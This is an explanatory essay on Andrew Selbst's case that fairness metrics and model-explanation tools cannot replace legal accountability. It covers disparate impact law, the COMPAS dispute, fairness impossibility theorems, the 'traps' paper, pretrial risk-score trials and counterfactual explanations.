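# Andrew Selbst on why fairness metrics and explanation tools cannot replace legal accountability

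## Fairness metrics, explanation tools and Selbst's part in the debate

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argues that mathematical measures of fairness and tools for explaining machine-learning models cannot replace legal accountability. In his view, whether an organisation has treated people fairly depends on much outside the model, which courts, regulators and other institutions have to examine.

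Selbst's main target is fair-ML, a field whose researchers try to make machine-learning systems fair, mostly by defining fairness mathematically and adjusting a model until it meets the definition. Their basic instrument is the fairness metric, a numerical comparison of how a model's outputs treat different groups. An explanation tool describes what drove a single decision, such as a refused loan, for instance by ranking the applicant's details by how much each one counted. Some tools instead produce a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change in the applicant's data that would have turned the refusal into an approval. "Formal methods" is a convenient name for both kinds of work, though in software engineering the phrase means the verification of programs.

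### Career and collaborations

Selbst worked as an engineer before studying law. According to his curriculum vitae, he earned degrees in physics and electrical engineering at MIT in 2004 and 2005 and designed circuits at two chip companies until 2008. He finished law school at Michigan in 2011, clerked for two federal judges, and spent 2017 to 2019 at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. According to the institute's profile *Andrew Selbst*, he studied whether legal ideas such as fault, liability and explanation need to be reconsidered for machine-learning systems. He joined UCLA in 2020.

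He has made much of his case together with technical researchers, and some of them had built the methods in question. The main joint papers are these:

- 2016, with Solon Barocas, now at Microsoft Research: *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which the two first posted in 2014. Can US employment law reach discrimination that nobody intended?
- 2018, with Barocas: *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. What do people want from an explanation of a model?
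- 2019, with the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the social scientists danah boyd and Janet Vertesi: *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. What does fair-ML leave out when it describes a system only by its inputs and outputs? (The paper's answer is a list of five "traps".)
- 2020, with Barocas and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan: *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. What must be true for such explanations to help the person who receives them?
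- 2022, with I. Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horwitz and Inioluwa Deborah Raji: *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. Do the systems under debate work at all?
- 2023, with Barocas: *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*. Can the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, act where discrimination law falls short?
- 2024, with Kumar and Venkatasubramanian: *Deconstructing Design Decisions*. How closely should courts look at the choices inside a machine-learning system?
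- 2025, with Jennifer Wang, Barocas and Venkatasubramanian: *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Which regulatory tools, designed for systems with one job, still suit models that can do many?

He wrote his 2021 article on algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented studies of a system's likely effects, alone.

### Discrimination without intent

The 2016 paper explains how an employer can discriminate without meaning to through data mining, which searches past records for patterns that predict who will do well. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained the same problem to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US regulator for workplace discrimination.

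Problems can start before anyone touches the data, when the employer has to turn "good employee" into something measurable. There are many defensible ways to do that, and some are harder on one group than another. The software then learns from examples. If a firm has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, the model learns to reject them too. If it has hired few older workers, its records hold little evidence about what makes older workers succeed. Coarse data add to the problem. A university's reputation is free to look up but may reveal very little about an applicant's skills, and members of some protected groups graduate from well-regarded universities less often.

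A model can also discriminate while being accurate. Evolv, a company that estimated which workers would soon quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was among its best predictors. American neighbourhoods are segregated enough for distance to track race, so Evolv dropped the factor, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst could offer no obvious rule for how closely a useful predictor may track race before an employer should drop it.

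The relevant law is the disparate impact doctrine of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, under which a neutral practice that harms a protected group may be unlawful even without intent. The plaintiff first shows that the practice produces a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same need and that the employer refuses to adopt.

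The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines provide the 80% rule as a rule of thumb for the first step. It compares each group's pass rate with that of the most successful group. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass a screening test, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, which is below 0.80 and so counts as evidence of a disparity. If 40% of women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the test would have met the threshold. The rule settles very little by itself, because an employer who fails it may still have a good defence and the calculation does not address the second or third step.

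Barocas and Selbst expected plaintiffs to lose at those later steps. Data mining is designed to find correlations with job performance, and under the guidelines, such correlations count as proof that a test is job related. So a model could pass even if the correlation reflects old prejudice, and they wrote that Title VII "would appear to bless its use". A faulty model is in theory easier to challenge, because the obvious alternative is a repaired one. But the plaintiff would first have to find the fault, and an employer who bought the software from a vendor may be unable to repair it. The testimony still called for "well considered use of data mining, not its abandonment", and it welcomed the computer scientists who were then starting to build tools for detecting bias. It also suggested remedies unrelated to the model, such as more training on the job or a workplace that suits people with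 families.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. On the office's reading, the law forbids only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, including the 80% rule, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Neither move repeals the statute. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to AI hiring tools, maintains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*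 that the statute's disparate impact provisions still cover those tools.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges in many US courts see these scores when they decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied this.

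ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people booked in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Both sides of the dispute relied on arrests, which are an imperfect sign of crime. The reporters treated every score above "low" as a flag, then compared three quantities.

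| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend whom the tool flagged | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those who reoffended whom the tool rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of those flagged who went on to reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its claim of bias on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than their Black counterparts to have received a low score. Northpointe pointed to the third row. A flag meant roughly the same thing for defendants of either race, and a judge had no reason to discount the score for one of them. Northpointe is now called equivant, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of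 bias.

Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's technique, saying that it had ignored the difference in reoffending rates between the groups and set the bar for a flag too low. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and that the gap in false positives grew to three to one when only "high" scores counted as flags. It later emerged that, among people it could not follow for two years, ProPublica had mistakenly kept those who reoffended and dropped those who did not. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the third row of the table but barely changes the first two, because each of those covers only people who reoffended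 or only people who did not.

### Why the two measures conflict

Each side had picked a reasonable metric. Predictive parity means equal positive predictive value across groups, and error rate balance means equal false positive and false negative rates. Two related metrics also come up often. Calibration means that at every score, not just above a cutoff, people reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Statistical parity means that the tool flags the same share of each group. The 80% rule is in effect a loose version of statistical parity.

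A small example shows why Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the numbers. In group A, 50 of 100 people reoffend, and a tool flags 30 of them plus 20 people who do not. In group B, 25 of 100 reoffend, and the tool flags 15 of them plus 10 who do not. In both groups, 60% of those flagged reoffend (30 of 50 and 15 of 25), so predictive parity holds. The tool also misses 40% of the reoffenders in each group. But it flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%, compared with 10 of 75 in group B, or 13%.

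Flagging 20 more harmless people in group B would close that gap by raising the group's false positive rate to 40%. But only a third of the flags in group B (15 out of 45) would then be correct, compared with 60% in group A, which would make Northpointe's complaint the valid one.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no cleverer tool escapes this. Write *p* for a group's base rate (the share who reoffend), PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then in any group

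$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

This follows from the definitions of the rates. The tool correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − *p* expresses the result as a fraction of the people who did not reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In the example, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 for group A and 1/3 for group B, so group A's false positive rate is three times group B's. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both figures are too high because they come from the file containing ProPublica's error, but the argument holds as long as the base rates differ.

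Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for tools that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend, and the same for people who do not. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Raghavan later wrote with Selbst.

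Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate *p*. That average is also the weighted average of *x*, the average score of those who reoffend, and *y*, the average score of those who do not, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only where prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal.

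Researchers often call these theorems "the impossibility of fairness", and Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes the two exceptions as exceedingly rare. The name slightly overstates the result, because the theorems rule out only a particular combination of metrics, and a developer who cares about one of them can usually satisfy it. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend any metric over another, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to choose. They also point out that the conflict applies equally to human decision-makers who assign risk scores.

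Chouldechova calculated the harm the choice can do. Suppose a court gives everyone with a flag a sentence 12 months longer than everyone without one. In the example above, people in group A who would never have reoffended serve an extra 4.8 months on average, and those in group B an extra 1.6. The difference is 12 months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and a flag may then be a benefit. With the same scores, group A's false positives would mean more help for group A.

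## Can a fairness metric show that a system is fair?

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which metric a fair risk score should satisfy. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that no metric can show that a court treats defendants fairly.

Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice or employment. A machine-learning model is only one part of such a system, which also includes judges, lawyers, rules and budgets. A guarantee about the model therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, and calling the model itself fair is a category error. They blame this error on abstraction, the practice of describing a system only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. This basic computer science technique makes software reusable, but it also leaves out much of what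 determines how people fare in a courtroom.

The paper describes five versions of the mistake, called traps, and its main example is the pretrial risk score. All five authors consider most work in fair-ML excellent on its own terms, and two of them, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had built fairness metrics themselves.

### The judge and the score

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which fairness should hold. An ordinary machine-learning engineer asks only how well a model's predictions match the labels in its data. Fair-ML researchers also ask whether the labels and records themselves put a group at a disadvantage. Selbst and colleagues want the frame to include the people and institutions that use the output.

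A pretrial tool usually predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. A judge then decides on release, bail or detention, and the fairness of that decision is what matters to the defendant. The judge may defer to the score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others.

Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, which satisfies statistical parity. The judge follows every recommendation to detain, but in one group she also detains 10% of the 70 people the tool would release, which adds 7. The court now detains 37 people in that group and 30 in the other, and the tool still passes its audit. If the tool instead recommended detaining 37 and 30, and the judge released 7 of the 37, an audit of the tool would find a disparity even though the court detained 30 people in each group.

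Real judges often depart from scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score calculated from age and criminal history. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge a printout of the score and a recommendation when the case number was even, and nothing when it was odd. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

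According to the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the tool recommended cash bail in 335 cases with a printout, and the judge released the person anyway in 162 of them (48%). It recommended release in 613 such cases, and the judge still required cash in 70 of them (11%), close to the 10% in the invented example.

It is harder to establish whether such departures affect some groups more than others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found signs in the same trial that the printout made the judge more lenient with women at every risk level and stricter with men the tool rated as risky. That would widen an existing gap between the sexes, although the score does not use gender. They found little effect on racial differences and call the evidence on gender only suggestive.

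These trials support the framing argument, but they also answer part of it, because the statisticians included the judge in the system they studied. They were pursuing a question in causal inference, not replying to Selbst. Their main obstacle was that nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. Randomisation gets around this. The number of unnecessary bail orders equals the number of people who would have stayed out of trouble, minus those among them whom the judge released. Nobody knows how many would have stayed out of trouble, but because chance decided which cases got a printout, their share should be about the same in both arms and cancel out when the researchers compare them.

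Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate, the rate of unnecessary bail, or the rate of releases followed by a new arrest. This held for white and non-white arrestees and for men and women. Following the tool's recommendations automatically would have produced more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, and more errors overall for non-white arrestees. The judge alone does better than the tool alone if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show that either is better. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

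Dwork and Ilvento had also reached the paper's conclusion formally. In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), they proved that parts that are fair in isolation do not necessarily make a fair system, and that seemingly unfair parts can sometimes be combined into a fair one. For example, a firm might hire everyone who passes two tests, each of which passes 50 of 100 applicants in each group. If the same 50 people pass both tests in group B, but only 25 people pass both in group A, the firm hires twice as many people from group B even though each test satisfies statistical parity.

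A theorem and field data give good support to the conclusion that a guarantee about a model doesn't carry over to the system. The charge of a category error seems too strong, though. If a judge follows a tool closely, the tool's disparities become the court's, and a metric can then be good evidence that the tool is doing harm, even though it can't certify that the court is fair. Selbst and colleagues also don't object to modelling people. They recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and they accept that including everything would lose the benefits of abstraction.

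### What a formula misses

Testing even a perfect model of the court for fairness would require a definition of fairness. The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the whole concept.

The impossibility results show that some fairness metrics conflict, and mathematics cannot determine which one to use. The choice depends on how the errors affect people. When software screens résumés, a false positive means the employer conducts an extra interview, while a false negative ends someone's application. In criminal justice, a false positive may keep a harmless person in jail. Selbst and colleagues go further and doubt that any formula is adequate, because fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable.

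**Procedural.** Whether a decision is legal often depends on how it was made. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, although the outcome is the same. A metric computed only from outcomes must give both employers the same score. In 2015 Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and three co-authors turned the EEOC's 80% rule into a formal measure and named it "disparate impact". The 2019 paper, which Friedler and Venkatasubramanian also co-wrote, criticises this work because the rule covers only the first step of the legal test.

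Fairness depends on context. Schools, employers and lenders routinely distinguish between people, and judging which distinctions are wrongful requires knowledge of the society. The law also varies with the attribute, the setting and the kind of organisation. Calculating a fairness metric involves similar choices. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, some of them data scientists at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, use age as an example in *Fair Enough?* (2023). A lender's decisions may look even-handed between applicants under 30 and those over 60, yet treat people aged 20 to 25 much worse than people aged 60 to 65, so the result depends on which age bands someone chooses beforehand. Regoli and colleagues cite the 2019 paper and agree with its general direction, calling a demand for "fair algorithms" nearly meaningless until society makes a number of further choices.

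Fairness is contestable because legislatures, courts and social movements keep changing what counts as discrimination. Selbst and colleagues warn that a developer who writes one definition into code takes a side in that dispute. For example, a fairness measure from 2015 encodes the 80% rule, a guideline that the EEOC proposed to rescind in 2026.

Researchers continue to define fairness mainly by outcomes. Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, examined 45 literature reviews in software engineering. All 45 defined fairness as an absence of discrimination in how results are distributed, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the software. Nineteen also mentioned procedural fairness, meaning an impartial, consistent and respectful process.

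Regoli and colleagues recall that the same problem arose after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers on educational and employment testing devised many statistical measures of fairness and found that they conflicted. That work had mostly faded by the late 1970s, probably in part because nobody could agree on the underlying ethical and legal principles. Selbst and colleagues fear that this time the field will settle on a formula and treat the problem as solved whenever a system satisfies it.

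The procedural objection is decisive against metrics that use only outcomes. It is weaker against causal definitions such as counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to stay the same if a person's race or sex were different, because such definitions are at least meant to represent the reason for a decision. They still do not show whether an employer refused a better alternative.

The argument from contestability seems weaker than the paper suggests, since people can also contest a formula. A written threshold is easier to find and amend than a judge's hunch, and Selbst and colleagues ask developers to keep value judgements visible so that others can revise them.

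Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, develop a defence along these lines. Selbst's collaborators Barocas and Raghavan helped to write it, but the paper addresses critics of technical work generally and does not go through the traps. It accepts that computing cannot solve social problems on its own and proposes four more modest uses:

- *Diagnostic*: measuring a problem precisely, as ProPublica did when it counted false positives.
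- *Formalizer*: forcing people to spell out what they want a system to do, which can change how they understand the problem.
- *Rebuttal*: showing what technical means cannot achieve. The impossibility results fit here.
- *Synecdoche*: using a piece of technology to draw public attention to an old injustice.

None of these requires a complete formula for fairness. The bail trial shows what the formalizer does, because to decide whether the judge or the tool did better, someone has to say how bad an unnecessary bail order is.

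In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018, later expanded), Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues reject the common definitions of fairness because a policy that satisfies one can leave the groups it was meant to protect worse off. They would have designers analyse the consequences of each available policy in its own setting. The first version came out before the traps paper, so it is not a reply to it. They agree with Selbst that passing a metric is not the same as being fair, but their remedy is better quantitative analysis.

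### New places and later effects

The portability trap is the mistake of expecting a tool that is fair in one setting to be fair in another. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and many fair-ML papers present fairness as a module that can be attached to any model. But each module relies on assumptions. Some require the data to reflect the facts that matter. Others require the groups to be basically alike in the ability at issue, so that any gap in the data is a distortion. An assumption that suits lending may be wrong for bail, and Selbst and colleagues expect problems even when a tool moves from one court to another.

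A second trial of the Public Safety Assessment supports them. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from a file, without a hearing. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning them into a recommendation. The table combines the Utah counts with those from Wisconsin. Each figure is a share of all cases in its arm of the trial, and "release" means release without cash bail.

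| | Wisconsin, no score | Wisconsin, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge required cash | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Tool advised against release, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge released, whatever the tool recommended | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |

In Wisconsin the judge was usually more lenient than the tool when they disagreed, and in Utah the judges were much harsher. Showing judges the score made almost no difference to the release rate in Wisconsin but raised it by about five percentage points in Utah. Anyone who had studied only the Wisconsin court would have expected the wrong results in Utah.

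The ripple effect trap concerns how introducing a tool changes the system around it. Defendants may learn to give more favourable answers, for example to the COMPAS question about how many of their friends have been arrested. Locking up dangerous people is only one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment, but it is the one for which a risk score is most relevant, so judges may start to give it more weight than rehabilitation. A newly elected government could also use a tool meant to reduce jail numbers to keep people in jail instead.

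Formal models can represent some of this. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what a bank's lending does to a group's credit scores. The paper appeared before the traps paper and cites Barocas and Selbst only for their earlier criticism of models without fairness constraints. The average change in a group's score is

$$\Delta\mu=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

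where π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(*x*) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in the borrower's score. Repaying raises a score and defaulting lowers it. People who get no loan stay where they are.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 100. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 20 points on average (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100), while one with a 50% chance loses 25. A disadvantaged group of 100 people includes 20 with an 80% chance and 30 with a 50% chance. A bank that cares only about profit lends to the 20, and the group's average score rises by 4 points. If a rule requires the bank to lend to half of each group, it lends to all 50, and the average falls by 3.5 points instead (20 × 20 − 30 × 25 = −350, spread over 100 people).

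Liu and colleagues proved that equal lending rates, whether among all applicants or only among those who would repay, can raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In their model, a bank that seeks only profit never lowers the average, provided that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than the borrower needs to benefit. Fairness rules help in more cases if the bank has been underestimating the group's ability to repay.

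This undercuts any claim that mathematics has to treat the world as unchanging. But the model covers a single round of lending, and its answer depends on Δ(*x*), which someone has to learn by studying borrowers. Liu and colleagues say their approach is only as good as that knowledge. I therefore read the ripple effect trap as a sound warning about metrics that ignore time, not as a limit on formal modelling.

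### Whether to build the tool

The last trap is solutionism, the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. A team that starts with a model and gradually adds context never reaches the question of whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest taking the traps in reverse order and asking:

1. Is a technical tool appropriate here at all? (solutionism)
2. Will it affect its surroundings predictably, so that it still addresses the same problem after it arrives? (ripple effects)
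3. Can it accommodate a notion of fairness that is procedural, contextual and contestable? (formalism)
4. Does it fit the place that will actually use it? (portability)
5. Does the analysis include the relevant people as well as the data? (framing)

For pretrial scores, a designer would begin with the aim of reducing detention. The designer would then compare a score with the existing human process and with policies that need no score, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default. If the score looks best, or the law requires one, the designer moves on to the other questions. Pilot studies can show whether judges follow the recommendations. A formal procedure can let defence lawyers challenge a score, and the documentation should state the tool's limits. A bad enough answer at any stage is a reason to stop.

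Green, who cites the traps paper, proposes reducing the social inequalities that give groups different base rates, and reducing the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision. Either would make the conflict between metrics less important.

Researchers can also treat the questions as a checklist. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) argue that several fields of AI research have become good at avoiding the traps while putting off dealing with the social risks behind them. Dean had helped to build the lending model, so the criticism comes partly from someone who works with mathematical models.

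An experiment can answer part of the solutionism question if it includes an arm with no score, as the Wisconsin trial did. From the trial's data, Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the court should withhold the printout in the vast majority of cases and provide it only for people with many risk factors. Even this policy would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point. The trial had no arm in which the county released non-violent defendants by default, so its data cannot establish whether default release would have been fairer than providing or withholding the printout.

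## Does explaining a model justify its decisions?

Fairness metrics compare groups, so a rejected loan applicant learns nothing from them about her own case. Developers build explanation tools to fill that gap. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) consider these tools necessary but argue that describing a model's rules often does not show whether the rules are justified.

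### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Selbst and Barocas think two properties set machine-learning models apart. Neither is secrecy or the need for specialists to read the code, which people often complain about when they object to automated decisions. Both of those problems are just as common without machine learning.

A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and entangled that nobody can work out in their head what it will do with a given input. A model is nonintuitive when people can follow its rules but cannot think of a sensible reason for them. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it would imply that people expected the opposite, whereas people have no idea what to expect from a nonintuitive rule.

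Selbst and Barocas cite a credit-scoring system described by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor in 1980. It gave applicants 39 points for living at their address for less than six months, 30 points for a stay of up to about a year and a half, and 27 for the two years after that. An applicant had to stay for seven and a half years to get back to 39. Selbst and Barocas use the system to illustrate complexity. This part of it is short enough for anyone to follow, but it is much harder to say why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone who has stayed three years.

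Disclosing the table shows what the rules are but not why they are the rules. Allowing only rules that reflect causes would not necessarily help, since the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation.

### Legal duties and technical tools

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a sample form lists 24 to choose from, including "length of employment". The lender doesn't have to say whether the employment was too short or why it matters.

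Congress wanted these notices to teach people about credit and to discourage discrimination. Selbst and Barocas think they are bad at discouraging discrimination. An applicant sees only her own refusal, so she can't tell whether the lender refuses black applicants more often than white ones. The notices can also fail to teach people about credit. Taylor imagined a points system with eight factors and an applicant who misses the pass mark by one point. A better result on any of the eight would have been enough, so all eight are equally the reason for the refusal.

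The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that this does not entitle anyone to an explanation. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that it is a right to explanation, whatever it is called, and that the information must at least enable people to exercise their legal rights. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that a right to explanation would be a complete remedy, partly because the explanations computer scientists can produce may not be what the law means by "logic".

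Developers can make a model easier to explain by keeping it simple from the start. They might use few variables, or require each variable to push the score in only one direction. Or they can build a complex model and explain it afterwards. Some tools approximate the whole model with a simpler one, such as a decision tree, but an accurate tree may have too many branches to read. Others, such as LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), estimate how much each input mattered to a single decision. These estimates apply only to that decision, though people naturally generalise from them.

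Another option is an interactive tool, such as Credit Karma's simulator, which lets people see how a new loan or credit card would affect their score. Selbst and Barocas worry that with a complex model, people would try a few changes, settle on a simple rule that fits the results, and be wrong.

### Why explanations depend on intuition

Selbst and Barocas found three reasons in the literature for wanting explanations. One is dignity, because people resent being subject to a process they can't understand, whatever the outcome. Selbst and Barocas accept this but say it gives little guidance on which explanation to provide, or how much accuracy to give up for it. Another is that people who know the rules can try to get a better result. Such explanations are useful, but they take the rules as given and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the designer to the applicant.

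Only the third reason, that people can evaluate rules they can see, concerns justification. Selbst and Barocas argue that this works only when someone already knows enough about the subject to recognise a good or bad rule. They call this knowledge intuition, which includes both common sense and professional expertise.

Their best example of intuition working well comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who studied a model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare. The model had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they could see at once that something was wrong. But the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma monitored their breathing and came to hospital earlier, and staff treated them faster and more intensively because they were at high risk. A hospital that trusted the model might have withheld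 the care that was keeping these patients alive.

Now suppose the model had relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead. Asthma affects breathing, so a doctor knows whether it should raise or lower the risk from pneumonia, but she has no such expectation about skin cancer. The link could be an accident of the data, or it could reflect something real, such as closer medical supervision. Inspecting the model won't show which. Even in the asthma case, intuition only revealed a problem, and explaining it required knowing how the hospital had treated its patients.

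Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies, and found that it relied mostly on snow in the background. A plausible explanation is that wolves are more often photographed in snow. But Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and the same explanation would have sounded just as plausible for huskies. Although the classifier shouldn't rely on snow in either case, their disagreement suggests that a plausible story is weak evidence of why a model learned something.

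A harder case comes from a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that such people make active, informed choices. The legal scholar Pauline Kim cautions that some unobserved trait may explain the pattern, or that it may be a coincidence. She would make it unlawful to use a model that disadvantages a protected group if nobody can explain such a relationship.

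Selbst and Barocas object that this makes legality depend on whether someone can think of a good story. The researchers behind the pneumonia and husky examples use the opposite default, rejecting obvious errors and letting other patterns stand. Neither default establishes whether the browser pattern is a sound basis for hiring. Kim's default at least puts the burden on the employer, who can investigate more easily than the applicant.

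### Counterfactual explanations and the lender

A counterfactual explanation gives people something to act on without disclosing the model. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000 and that it would have approved her at £45,000. Wachter and colleagues hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time.

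Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, found that the usefulness of this advice, and of the reasons in US credit notices, depends on four assumptions:

1. A change in a feature, such as income, corresponds to something a person can do.
2. The lender's data are enough to put changes in different features on a common scale.
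3. The features matter only to this decision, not to the rest of the person's life.
4. The model stays the same over time, never reverses direction as a feature increases, and gives only a yes or a no.

Suppose a lender gives applicants two points for every $10,000 of income and one point for every year in their current job, and approves those who score at least 15. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and three years in her job scores 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. She would reach 15 with either another $10,000 of income or two more years in her job.

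Dollars and years have no common unit, so the lender has to invent one to decide which change is smaller. The usual method divides each change by the amount that the feature typically varies in the lender's data. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and time in a job by two years, the $10,000 raise counts as 0.5 and the two-year wait as 1, so the lender advises the applicant to earn more. If time in a job typically varies by five years, the wait counts as 0.4, and the lender advises her to stay in her job. The advice changes because the other people in the data are different, even though the applicant and the approval rule are the same.

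Suppose she follows the first piece of advice and takes a new job at $60,000. Her years in the job drop to zero, her score falls to 12, and the lender refuses her again. A new job would have to pay $75,000 to get her the loan. If she instead stayed in her current job for one more year and got a $5,000 raise, she would reach 15 (2 × 5.5 + 4), although neither change would be enough alone. The advice to earn $10,000 more was true only if everything else stayed the same, but changing jobs also reset her years in the job.

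The other assumptions can fail too. The applicant may want the new job for its health insurance, regardless of how it affects her credit. Under the scoring system Taylor described, someone who had lived at an address for four months would lose points by staying there. An explanation of how to get a loan may only cover a high-interest loan, which she might not want.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They suggested offering several counterfactuals instead of only the nearest, and combining a change in income with a change in career to make the result realistic. They also wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, as Barocas and colleagues report, so that an applicant who makes the changes gets the loan even if the lender has since replaced its model. That deals with unstable models, but it wouldn't necessarily help the applicant who changed jobs, because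 a counterfactual assumes her other details stay the same.

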